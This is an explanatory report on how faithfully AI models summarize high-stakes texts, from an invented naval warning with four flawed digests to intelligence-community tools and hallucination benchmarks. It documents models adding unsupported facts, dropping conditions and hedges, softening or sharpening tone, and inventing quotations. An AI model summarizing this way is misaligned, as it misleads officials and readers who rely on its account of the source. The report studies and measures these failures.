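# How faithful are AI summaries of high-stakes messages?

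## What makes a summary faithful, and in what ways can it fail?

Automatic summarization means using a computer program to shorten a text while keeping the most important information. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time their programs picked sentences out of the original. Since about 2020, large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed the field because they can condense almost any text on request in fluent prose.

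Some officials now read an AI summary of a high-stakes message instead of the original. The source text is the full message, report or set of reports, and the digest is the short version the official reads. A digest is faithful when it agrees with its source text in content, in strength (how certain or forceful the statements are) and in balance (how much room the threatening and reassuring parts get). *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as a reduction of a source by selection, generalisation or both, according to what is important in it. Selection can leave out something important, and generalisation can replace an exact word with a vague one.

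### How a language model writes a summary

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, describe the usual method as a labelling task, in which a program labels each sentence 1 or 0 and the sentences labelled 1 make up the summary. An abstractive summary has new wording. The survey illustrates the difference with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel. The extractive summary is three sentences from the article, none of which contains his first name. The abstractive summary opens with a sentence that isn't in the article and gives his full name, the stunt, the wheel and the date.

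The survey calls extractive summaries inherently faithful, which is too strong. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to check 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems, and the checkers found at least one problem in 30% of them. One summary of an article about clearing rubbish from Mount Everest placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Both fragments are in the article, but the climbers died trying to reach the summit. The most common problem was a word or phrase such as "he" or "that's why" copied without the text it referred to. In 4.9% of the summaries, the copied text had no such flaw but still misled, for instance through a one-sided choice of sentences. These were older systems tested on 100 news articles, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the results show that a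 summary can be unfaithful even when all its text is copied from the source.

A language model, asked for a summary, normally produces an abstractive one. It takes in the source text together with an instruction and then puts out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, given the source and the summary so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. For a source $D$ and a summary made of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the probability of the whole summary is

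$$p(S \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid D, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}).$$

The model may reproduce a sentence word for word, but only if those words are the likely continuation. Both the source text and the model's training affect the probabilities. Suppose the summary so far reads "They will fire on our ships". The next token could be "if" or a full stop. Both are good English, and the formula doesn't compare the finished sentence with the source.

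*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) attributed unfaithful summaries partly to training. Developers trained summarization models to give high probability to the words of a reference summary, which does not necessarily reward them for sticking to the document. The models in that study were small by today's standards, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that much newer models still added unsupported details and contradicted the document, even when given the document.

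### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

Faithfulness depends on how a summary relates to its source, regardless of whether either text is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary with the words "water is odorless" would be correct about water but unfaithful to the passage. Conversely, a faithful summary of a false report is false.

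The distinction matters in practice when the message comes from an adversary. The sentence "We do not seek war" may be a lie, but a faithful summary still includes it, because the official has to decide whether to believe it and can't do that if the summary leaves it out.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that its source lacks. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested summarized an article about a London mayoral election and correctly supplied the year, 2016, which the article did not give. They argue that such additions are acceptable when they improve the summary and it fits both the document and the background facts, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Bao and colleagues likewise use a "benign" label for unsupported content that a reader would accept or even welcome.

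This tolerance for accurate additions seems reasonable for a news reader, but it suits an adversary's message badly, because what a government chooses to mention is evidence of what it intends. If a summary adds, correctly, that the other side moved missiles last week, its reader will assume that the other side chose to mention them. An analyst can supply that context, but should make clear that it comes from the analyst and not from the message.

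The line between faithful and unfaithful summaries is also less clear than the definition suggests. Bao and colleagues used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting this kind of error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.75 on the clear cases, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was counted as a separate category. In the first round, before they had discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

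### One message and four bad digests

The following message is invented. A government at odds with its neighbour sends it during a naval crisis:

> Our forces are on higher alert. If your ships enter the closed zone, we will fire on them. We may have to consider further steps. We do not seek war. Our envoy can meet yours on Thursday.

The message's five sentences stand in for a long letter or a week of cables, where the same five points would be scattered over many pages and a reader would need a summary. The four summaries below, also invented, each fail in a different way.

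| Digest | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Their forces are on higher alert. They will fire on our ships if these enter the closed zone. They may have to consider further steps. | The last two sentences are gone. |
| Hardened | Their forces are on higher alert. They will fire on our ships and are considering further steps. They do not seek war. Their envoy can meet ours on Thursday. | The "if" clause and the "may" are gone. |
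| Soothing | They express concern about the situation and offer talks on Thursday. | "Concern" replaces the alert, the threat and the further steps. |
| Deadline | Their forces are on higher alert. We have 48 hours to clear the closed zone, and they will fire on ships that enter it. They may have to consider further steps. They do not seek war. Their envoy can meet ours on Thursday. | The 48 hours are new. |

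The deadline digest contains a fabrication, meaning content that is unsupported or contradicted by the source. Maynez and colleagues distinguish additions from distortions. An addition introduces something the source never mentioned, such as the 48 hours here. A distortion rearranges the source's own material. For example, one of their systems called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", though the article mentions him as a likely rival candidate. We can only guess why a model would add a deadline, but ultimatums often include one, so a deadline is a plausible next phrase after a threat to fire.

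Nothing in the truncated digest is false, and a checker who compared each of its three sentences with the message would pass them all. The digest fails by omission, leaving out something in the source that would matter to the reader's judgment. A digest that is true in every sentence but misleads through its selection is a selective digest, and a later section works out how far one can move an estimate of threat. Omissions are hard to catch because a missing fact, unlike a fabricated claim, leaves no words to check, a problem central to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026).

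Every summary leaves things out, so not every missing fact counts as an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of clinical notes written by AI, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) concede that a concise note can rightly leave out facts that came up in the consultation. They also found that about a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. Omission is therefore a matter of degree, because a fact can be missing from the line where a reader would look for it but still be mentioned in passing elsewhere.

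The hardened digest has lost a hedge and a condition. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "somewhat" or "possibly" (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026). For medical text, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) distinguish in *Possible or Definite?* between the cue, which is the wording that shows how committed the writer is, and the target, which is the claim it applies to. In the invented message, "may" is a cue and "have to consider further steps" is its target. They also grade the cues, with "likely" and "probable" on one level, "possible", "may" and "cannot exclude" on a weaker one, and "unclear" on another. A summary can therefore contain a hedge and still change the strength of the claim. People make such changes too. Fox and colleagues found a clinician's note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

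Omitting the condition (the "if" part) of a threat or promise does more damage than the number of missing words suggests. Suppose a message reads, "If your ships enter the closed zone, we will fire on them." Its recipient can avoid the attack by keeping the ships out, but someone who sees only the summary "They will fire on our ships" can't learn that from it. The summary omits seven words, but it is also a fabrication because the source does not support an unconditional threat. Failure types overlap like this, and studies that count errors do not all classify them the same way.

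Softening and sharpening describe the effect on tone, regardless of what caused it. Softening makes a message sound milder than the source text, as the soothing digest does, and sharpening makes it sound more hostile or more definite. The hardened and truncated digests both sharpen the message, though only the hardened one changes any sentences. Dropping a hedge can also make a message friendlier than its author intended, as it would if "Our envoy may be able to meet yours on Thursday" lost its "may". The soothing digest is the hardest of the four to classify because "concern" is a generalisation, and a lenient reader could argue that a government threatening to open fire is, among other things, concerned.

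### Why no digest is neutral

One might hope to avoid all this by asking for a plain digest with just the important parts. But important to whom? Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, gives the question a mathematical form. He treats a text as a collection of units of meaning. Let $d_i$ be the share of the source text that unit $i$ takes up, and $k_i$ the strength with which the reader already has that unit in mind. A few requirements follow from common sense: between two units equally present in the source, the one less familiar to the reader should count for more, and between two equally familiar units, the one more present in the source should. Together with two technical conditions, they force the importance of a unit into the form

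$$\frac{1}{C} \cdot \frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight on matching the source and on telling the reader something new, and $C$ makes the values add up to 1.

In a made-up example, each sentence of the invented message counts as one unit, so every $d_i$ is 0.2, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1. A naval officer who has followed the alert and the closed zone for days might have a $k$ of 0.4 for the alert, 0.3 for the threat to fire, and 0.1 for each of the other sentences. The alert then gets 7% of the importance, the threat 9%, and the last three sentences 28% each. A diplomat who has spent the week arranging the envoy's visit might have a $k$ of 0.4 for the envoy, 0.3 for "We do not seek war", and 0.1 for each of the rest. The alert, the threat and the further steps then get 28% each, the denial of war 9%, and the envoy 7%. If there is room for three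 sentences, the truncated digest is the one the diplomat should get, but it omits two of the officer's three most important sentences.

The formula also has no separate term for how much it matters if a reader misses a unit. It only counts how much of the source the unit takes up and how new it is, and an "if" takes up very little of any text. Peyrard's framework can represent a reader's special interests through low values of $k$, if somebody sets them. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) treats importance as separate from likelihood. Its example is a weather report that lists high winds, a high UV index, heavy rain, low visibility and a typhoon. Anyone who hears about the typhoon can guess the wind and the rain, but the UV index has to be stated, and whether it is worth including depends on who is going outside.

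Models are consistent in what they keep when they summarize. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by asking for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracking which questions about the document a reader could still answer from each summary.

The ten-word summaries of clinical trial abstracts kept the subject of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results, which help a reader judge how far to trust a finding, mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Three physicians rated the question about significant results 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' behaviour implied a rating of 2.5.

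*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that, across all its material, each model's priorities were almost identical from one run to the next (a correlation of 0.98) but matched those of human experts only weakly (0.24). The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard, since they correlated with one another at 0.60 for meeting transcripts and at only 0.16 for astrophysics papers. But the models matched the experts weakly even where the experts largely agreed.

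Agreement about which details are important improves when somebody writes down what the summary is for. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the two agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although that comparison also used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. Sparck Jones had already made a similar argument about summaries in general. She called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp, because what a summary should contain depends on the situation, the audience and the intended use, which remains true even though the technology she wrote about is obsolete.

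### What makes a message high-stakes

A message is high-stakes here when small differences in its wording change the right response and its reader has little time to go back to the original. Medicine offers the nearest documented parallel for the first condition. Du and colleagues point out that a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, whereas a definite one may lead straight to treatment. A summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" therefore changes what the doctor should do.

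The same is true of the invented message. The obvious course for an official who reads it in full is to keep the ships out of the zone and send someone on Thursday. The hardened digest makes an attack look likely wherever the ships are, which is a reason to disperse them or even to shoot first. After reading the soothing digest, the official might let a patrol sail into the closed zone. The deadline digest imposes a time limit that the other side never set, and after the truncated one nobody would send an envoy, because nobody would know of the offer. These are inferences from an example built to make them easy. Studies of model summaries have dealt mainly with clinical notes, news, meetings and scientific papers, and have not tested how officials would respond to such digests in a real crisis.

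Rereading the source would repair all four, but it takes time. An official with a free afternoon can ask for the source text and find the envoy in it. If the official has only twenty minutes for several hundred pages, they have to choose which digests to doubt, and the truncated one gives them little reason to doubt it because its three sentences are accurate.

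## Where do AI digests already stand between officials and the original text?

Heads of government have always depended on other people to read for them. *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service that collects and processes information for them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published the article, which a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin. Staff were shortening messages for leaders long before language models existed, sometimes with bad results, as a later section describes. Now a model does some of the reading. Public sources show this clearly for analysts, but much less clearly for the leaders they serve.

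### From an intercept to the leader's desk

According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, the US National Security Agency has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the small share of intercepted communications that matters. The software doesn't produce digests at this step, but it can have a similar effect, because if it ranks a call between two foreign commanders low among millions of others, a human may never read it.

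An analyst then compares the translated call with other reports and drafts an assessment. Colleagues and other agencies review it, and a few assessments reach the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary for the US president. According to *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads that brief.

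A diplomatic cable goes through the foreign ministry instead. A public statement can take either route, or reach the leader directly through the news. AI digests have also appeared there. For example, the Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, opens with three bullet points labelled "AI generated".

Software can also direct analysts to a text without condensing it, so they can't stop at a short version as readers of a digest can. Linda Weissgold, who retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director for analysis, described a system that alerted analysts at home to important developments. The alerts couldn't include what had happened, because that was classified, so analysts had to come in to find out.

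### Osiris and the open sources

The best-documented digests are of open sources, meaning material that anyone can read or buy. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used Osiris, a tool developed by the CIA. It writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and has a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that Osiris ran on several commercial models, which he wouldn't name.

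Such tools existed before Osiris. In a 2019 operation against fentanyl trafficking, three years before ChatGPT came out, the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to write evidence summaries for US agencies.

Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, stressed that Osiris "does not produce analytic products" and only helps a specialist make sense of large volumes of text. She had been the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early that year. On her account, analysts who know the subject read the Osiris digests, which is a safeguard. But neither she nor Bajak gives an error rate for the summaries or says how often analysts open the source. Annotations may help an analyst check what is in a summary, but they are less useful for finding what it omits.

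In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system, Starks (2026) confirmed in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. A source told him that the breach had not affected classified networks. Starks does not name the system, so it may not have been Osiris. He quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who pointed out that such systems have to stay connected to the public internet and that an intruder could learn from analysts' searches what US intelligence is worried about. An intruder could presumably learn the same from questions that analysts type into a chatbot.

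### The CIA's first AI-written report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, revealed in a Washington speech that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much the AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, in its headline. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico report, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says the agency used AI to "generate" a report, which leaves open whether a person edited it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, hosted the event, and its own write-up, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, describes the report only as "AI-assisted".

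These four short versions of one remark differ in strength, just as digests do. Either some of the writers sharpened what Ellis said or others softened it. None of the writers says what the report was about, who its readers were, or whether an analyst checked it before it went out. The report may not have summarized any adversary's message.

Ellis's plans are better documented. He said that AI "co-workers" would help analysts to "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", the agency's rules for sound analysis. Semafor reported that all the CIA's analytic platforms would have them within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

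He also promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which seems to conflict with the first item on his list. Key judgments, the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence assessment, are a digest of it, and whoever drafts them makes a first choice about what matters. An analyst who has read all the underlying reports can correct a poor draft, but one who has read only Osiris summaries of them is less likely to notice an omission, because a model has both summarized the evidence and drafted the conclusions.

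### GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department has given almost everyone who works for it access to general-purpose chatbots. Its platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In September 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, for about 3 million military and civilian staff, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

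The reported user numbers have risen quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave 1.5 million *daily* users in mid-June, up from 80,000 at the launch. Less than a week later, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave the same figure for workers who use the platform, without specifying daily use. The June figure may well have been a running total of everyone who had tried the platform, in which case "daily" was a mistake. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the figure at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. By late September, officials claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

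None of these numbers shows how many people use GenAI.mil to summarize, or what they summarize. A clerk who tidies up an email and an intelligence officer who condenses a foreign ministry's statement count the same. Officials have mostly described office work, including the reports to Congress in Hale's headline. In October 2026, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, described a purpose closer to intelligence work. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reported that he pointed to the platform as a way to draw insights from repositories that staff previously couldn't use effectively.

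Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said in November that his team had built a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House task force on the football World Cup. The tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. It helped officials respond to events on the ground, which is very different from interpreting a threat by another government, but the time saved shows why people want such tools when events move fast.

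Oversight has not kept pace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported the findings in October.

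### The case for reading digests

Officials defend these tools mainly by pointing to the volume of text. Sensors, intercepts and the internet produce far more than analysts can read, so without a digest, a report often goes unread. Bajak found agencies afraid that the growth of data would overwhelm them, and Ewbank warned of "obsolescence and irrelevance" for services that don't adapt. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, makes a similar prediction in *Software-Defined Intelligence*.

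A hypothetical analyst has four hours for reading, reads 250 words a minute and receives 100 reports of 2,000 words each. In that time the analyst can read 60,000 words, or 30 reports, leaving 70 unread. If a model writes a 100-word digest of each report, the analyst can read all 100 digests in 40 minutes and still have time for 25 full reports. The analyst reads five fewer reports in full but sees something of every report.

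If only one of the 100 reports matters, an analyst who picks 30 at random has a 30% chance of reading it. With digests, the chance is the probability $q$ that the report's digest makes the analyst open it, provided that no more than 25 digests prompt the analyst to open the original. Digests therefore improve on random picking if $q$ is above 0.3. But analysts don't pick at random, and if an experienced analyst would find the right report 70% of the time from the sender and subject line alone, $q$ has to be above 0.7. The case for digests depends on their keeping the detail that would make a reader want the original, which a digest may omit.

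The argument also gets weaker as the text gets shorter and more important. It is strong for a week of foreign broadcasts, which no minister would read. A letter from one head of government to another is normally short enough to read in full, and a leader who reads only a digest saves a few minutes at most. In a crisis, though, the letter can arrive with hundreds of pages of cables and intercepts that bear on what it means.

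### What officials promise about human control

Officials have said for years that people will keep making the important decisions. Ellis repeated this in April, according to The Decoder. In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told technology companies at the Amazon Web Services Summit that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he also promised to take "smart risks" and not to wait for a risk-free approach (Ratcliffe, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, described guidelines that it said did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools would require.

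In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump directed the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

The agencies' promises cover only decisions, so even if every agency keeps its promise, a digest can affect what a leader knows before deciding. A president who decides alone whether to disperse the fleet has full control in Ratcliffe's sense, even if the only account of the adversary's message on the desk omits the "if". Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, offered a more relevant safeguard at the April event. According to SCSP, he argued that analysts should be free to experiment with AI as long as policymakers don't see the unrefined output. That would put a human reader between the model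 and the leader, though it helps only if that person has seen the source text.

### Do the digests reach leaders?

The most direct public claim that AI digests already reach officials in place of the original text is a sentence in The Cipher Brief: "Some AI-generated products are being disseminated to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement." The author gives no source, and the sentence comes in a passage about satellite and drone imagery, just after a description of software that picks out objects in military video, so it may not refer to summaries of messages. The author later imagines an ambassador questioning an AI system about the latest threats half an hour before meeting a foreign counterpart, and writes that "elements of this reality exist today". The example that follows concerns targeting rather than messages: in the 38-day US air campaign against Iran, AI combined targeting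 data to support strikes on about 13,000 targets. The author also writes that platforms such as Osiris are beginning to let policymakers question intelligence in this way, but names no policymaker who does so.

Even less is public about other governments. Semafor notes that, like the CIA, MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) was using AI in 2024. Sir Richard Moore, who has led MI6, said at the April event that AI shortens the time between picking up battlefield information and acting on it. Neither statement shows whether British ministers read AI digests or the original text.

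None of these accounts describes a head of government reading an AI digest of an adversary's message in a crisis. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because agencies keep such things secret. In 2024, before most of the expansion described here, Mulchandani refused to tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

A leader could also depend on a model's digest without ever seeing one. Suppose an adversary broadcasts the naval warning from the invented message, and a tool like Osiris condenses it and drops the "if" clause. An analyst short of time relies on the digest to write a paragraph in their own words, and an editor shortens that paragraph for the morning brief. The leader would then read a text that people had written and approved, with nothing to show that a model had removed the condition. This chain is an inference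 from how the tools and the briefing process work, and no public source documents a case.

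## How often do models add or change facts when they summarize?

Researchers usually call it a hallucination when a model puts something into a summary that the source text doesn't support. Published rates range from about 3% of summaries to over 70%. Much of that spread comes from which texts researchers choose, what they count as an error and how they score the summaries, rather than from the models.

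### How researchers count fabrications

The most thorough method starts by splitting a summary into separate claims. The deadline digest from the naval example contains six: the higher alert, the 48-hour deadline, the threat to fire on ships that enter the zone, the possible further steps, the denial of war and the envoy. A person or program then compares each claim with the source text. The message supports every claim except the 48-hour deadline. The usual statistic is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, so this digest counts as one failure.

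The summary would also count as one failure if all six claims were false, or if the only mistake were the envoy's job title, because a per-summary rate ignores the number and seriousness of errors. The rate also depends on the summary's length. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing an error and one with 20 claims has an 18% chance.

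Human annotators can do the comparison, but they are slow and expensive. A trained classifier is a fairly small model that has learned from labelled examples to score how well a source supports a text. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that is given the source and the summary and told to look for unsupported content. Both can also score a whole summary without splitting it. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors both ways and found that neither was consistently better. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of one small classifier from 53% to 67% on a set of difficult summaries, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better on average when it judged whole summaries.

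### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known running count of these errors comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting fabrications. Its first leaderboard used 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words. By 2025 the leading models' scores were close together, and Vectara replaced the test with a harder one. The new test has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and politics. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and Vectara classes about half as high-complexity, such as a page from a video processor's reference manual.

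Vectara asks each model to summarize an article in no more than a fifth of its original length, using only what the article contains and without inferring anything. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count against a model, though Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

When the new test opened, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Five other reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also exceeded 10%: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Across models, rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length.

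The evidence on whether reasoning makes summaries worse is mixed. Tamber and colleagues used different texts and a different scoring method, and found that a reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the lowest rate of 12 models. Another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a lower rate than GPT-4o. Vectara's announcement doesn't explain its result. One possible explanation is that reasoning models draw more conclusions from an article, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are correct. If so, some of the gap consists of accurate additions, which matter more in a summary of an adversary's message than in a summary of the news.

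All these models have since had successors. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a third-party catalogue entry for the project, lists 11 May 2026 as the last update, HHEM-2.3 as the scoring model, and more than 100 ranked models. The launch figures date from late 2025, so they are a poor guide to which model does best now.

Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that fabrication is common, and its announcement ends by advertising its detector and correction tool. The articles are also not public, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check the scores either. However, Vectara employees co-wrote the two studies that have done most to expose the weaknesses of automatic detectors, including Vectara's own.

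### What human annotators found

One of those studies, FaithBench, examined what automatic detectors get wrong. Bao and colleagues took summaries from the older leaderboard and kept the passages on which five popular detectors disagreed most. Some of these passages had been designed to mislead models, such as a text that mixes facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The final set has 75 passages, most between about 100 and 400 words long, each summarized by 10 models from 2024 or earlier. People then marked every suspect phrase in the summaries.

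Clear and unwelcome fabrications appeared in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest share of the ten models, and in 73% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The passages were unusually hard, so these rates can't be taken as rates for ordinary work. They do show that models can fabricate even when summarizing short texts. A 200-word passage is about as long as a diplomatic note, and any of these models can easily take in that much text.

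The models' ranking also depended on what counted as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when only clear and unwelcome fabrications counted. It fell to seventh when harmless additions and doubtful cases counted too, because the worst problem in 21% of its summaries was a harmless addition.

The detectors did badly when Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. Random guessing gets 50%. The best detector, which splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check them, got 62%. GPT-4o as a simple judge got 56%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 got 55%. Nine of the 13 detectors in a breakdown of errors failed mainly by passing clear fabrications as faithful, which accounted for over 70% of their mistakes.

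This test is unfair to the detectors in one respect, because it includes only passages that some of them had disagreed about. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with its best prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% on three other collections of summaries. So automatic scoring works tolerably on ordinary errors and poorly on subtle ones. A changed "may" or a misplaced "if" is presumably closer to the subtle kind.

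Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method in which the judge model reads other summaries of the same passage, with the errors that people marked in them, before it scores a summary. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. The judge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 good ones (87%). But the method needs human-annotated summaries of the same text, which won't exist for a message that has just arrived.

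### Why one model has several rates

An imperfect detector changes the rate it reports. Let $r$ be the true share of summaries with a fabrication, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of good summaries that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = r\,s + (1 - r)\,f.$$

With the FaithJudge figures, $s$ is 0.81 and $f$ is 0.13. If the true rate is 40%, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out, and the reported rate is 41%. If the true rate is 5%, the same detector reports 17%, because there are so many good summaries to flag by mistake. (It would probably raise fewer false alarms on easier texts, so 17% is a pessimistic figure.)

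In Vectara's best result, HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of the summaries were false alarms. That figure doesn't limit how many fabrications HHEM missed. If it caught half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 6.6%. Most detectors in FaithBench erred mainly by missing fabrications, so the lowest rates on a leaderboard are less trustworthy than the high ones.

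Different judges can report different numbers of fabrications for the same texts and outputs. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were a mix of summaries, answers to questions and short business descriptions written from data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging its own responses, flagged fabrications in 31 of them, while o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71.

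| Model | Texts | Who scored them | Share with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FaithBench (hard passages) | People, clear and unwelcome cases only | 40% |
| GPT-4o | FaithBench (hard passages) | People, all cases including doubtful and harmless ones | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 150 summaries from another collection, RAGTruth | FaithJudge with o3-mini | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 511 mixed responses | FaithJudge with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% |
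| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 511 mixed responses | FaithJudge with o3-mini | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 511 mixed responses | FaithJudge with Llama 4 Maverick | 14% |

The judges agreed more on rankings than on rates. All three put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models they compared, and two put Gemini 2.0 Flash first. A buyer can therefore learn something from a leaderboard about which of two models fabricates more. But a ministry can't learn from it how many of its own digests will be wrong, because its texts, prompts and definition of a serious error will be different.

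### AI assistants and the news

In the tests described so far, a model summarizes one text. People also ask AI assistants about the news, and the assistant finds several sources and condenses them into an answer. One of the largest studies of this use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part.

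In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other two ran on their default models. In each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing.

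They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, for instance when a cited page did not contain the claim. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The assistants hardly differed in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

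The 45% includes answers with missing links or too little background, so it is not a fabrication rate. Some of the inaccurate answers were also faithful to an out-of-date page. One answer about bird flu described a vaccine trial as under way and cited a BBC article from 2006. The raters worked for organizations that lose readers to these products, and they knew which assistant had written each answer or could often have guessed. These limits don't mean the errors were imaginary, but they are a reason to put more weight on the parts of the study that anyone can check against a page.

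Direct quotations are the easiest of those parts to check, because the words are either in the source or they aren't. Of the 1,053 answers with a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. The share was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. In one answer about a strike by refuse collectors, Perplexity invented two quotations and, in a third, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

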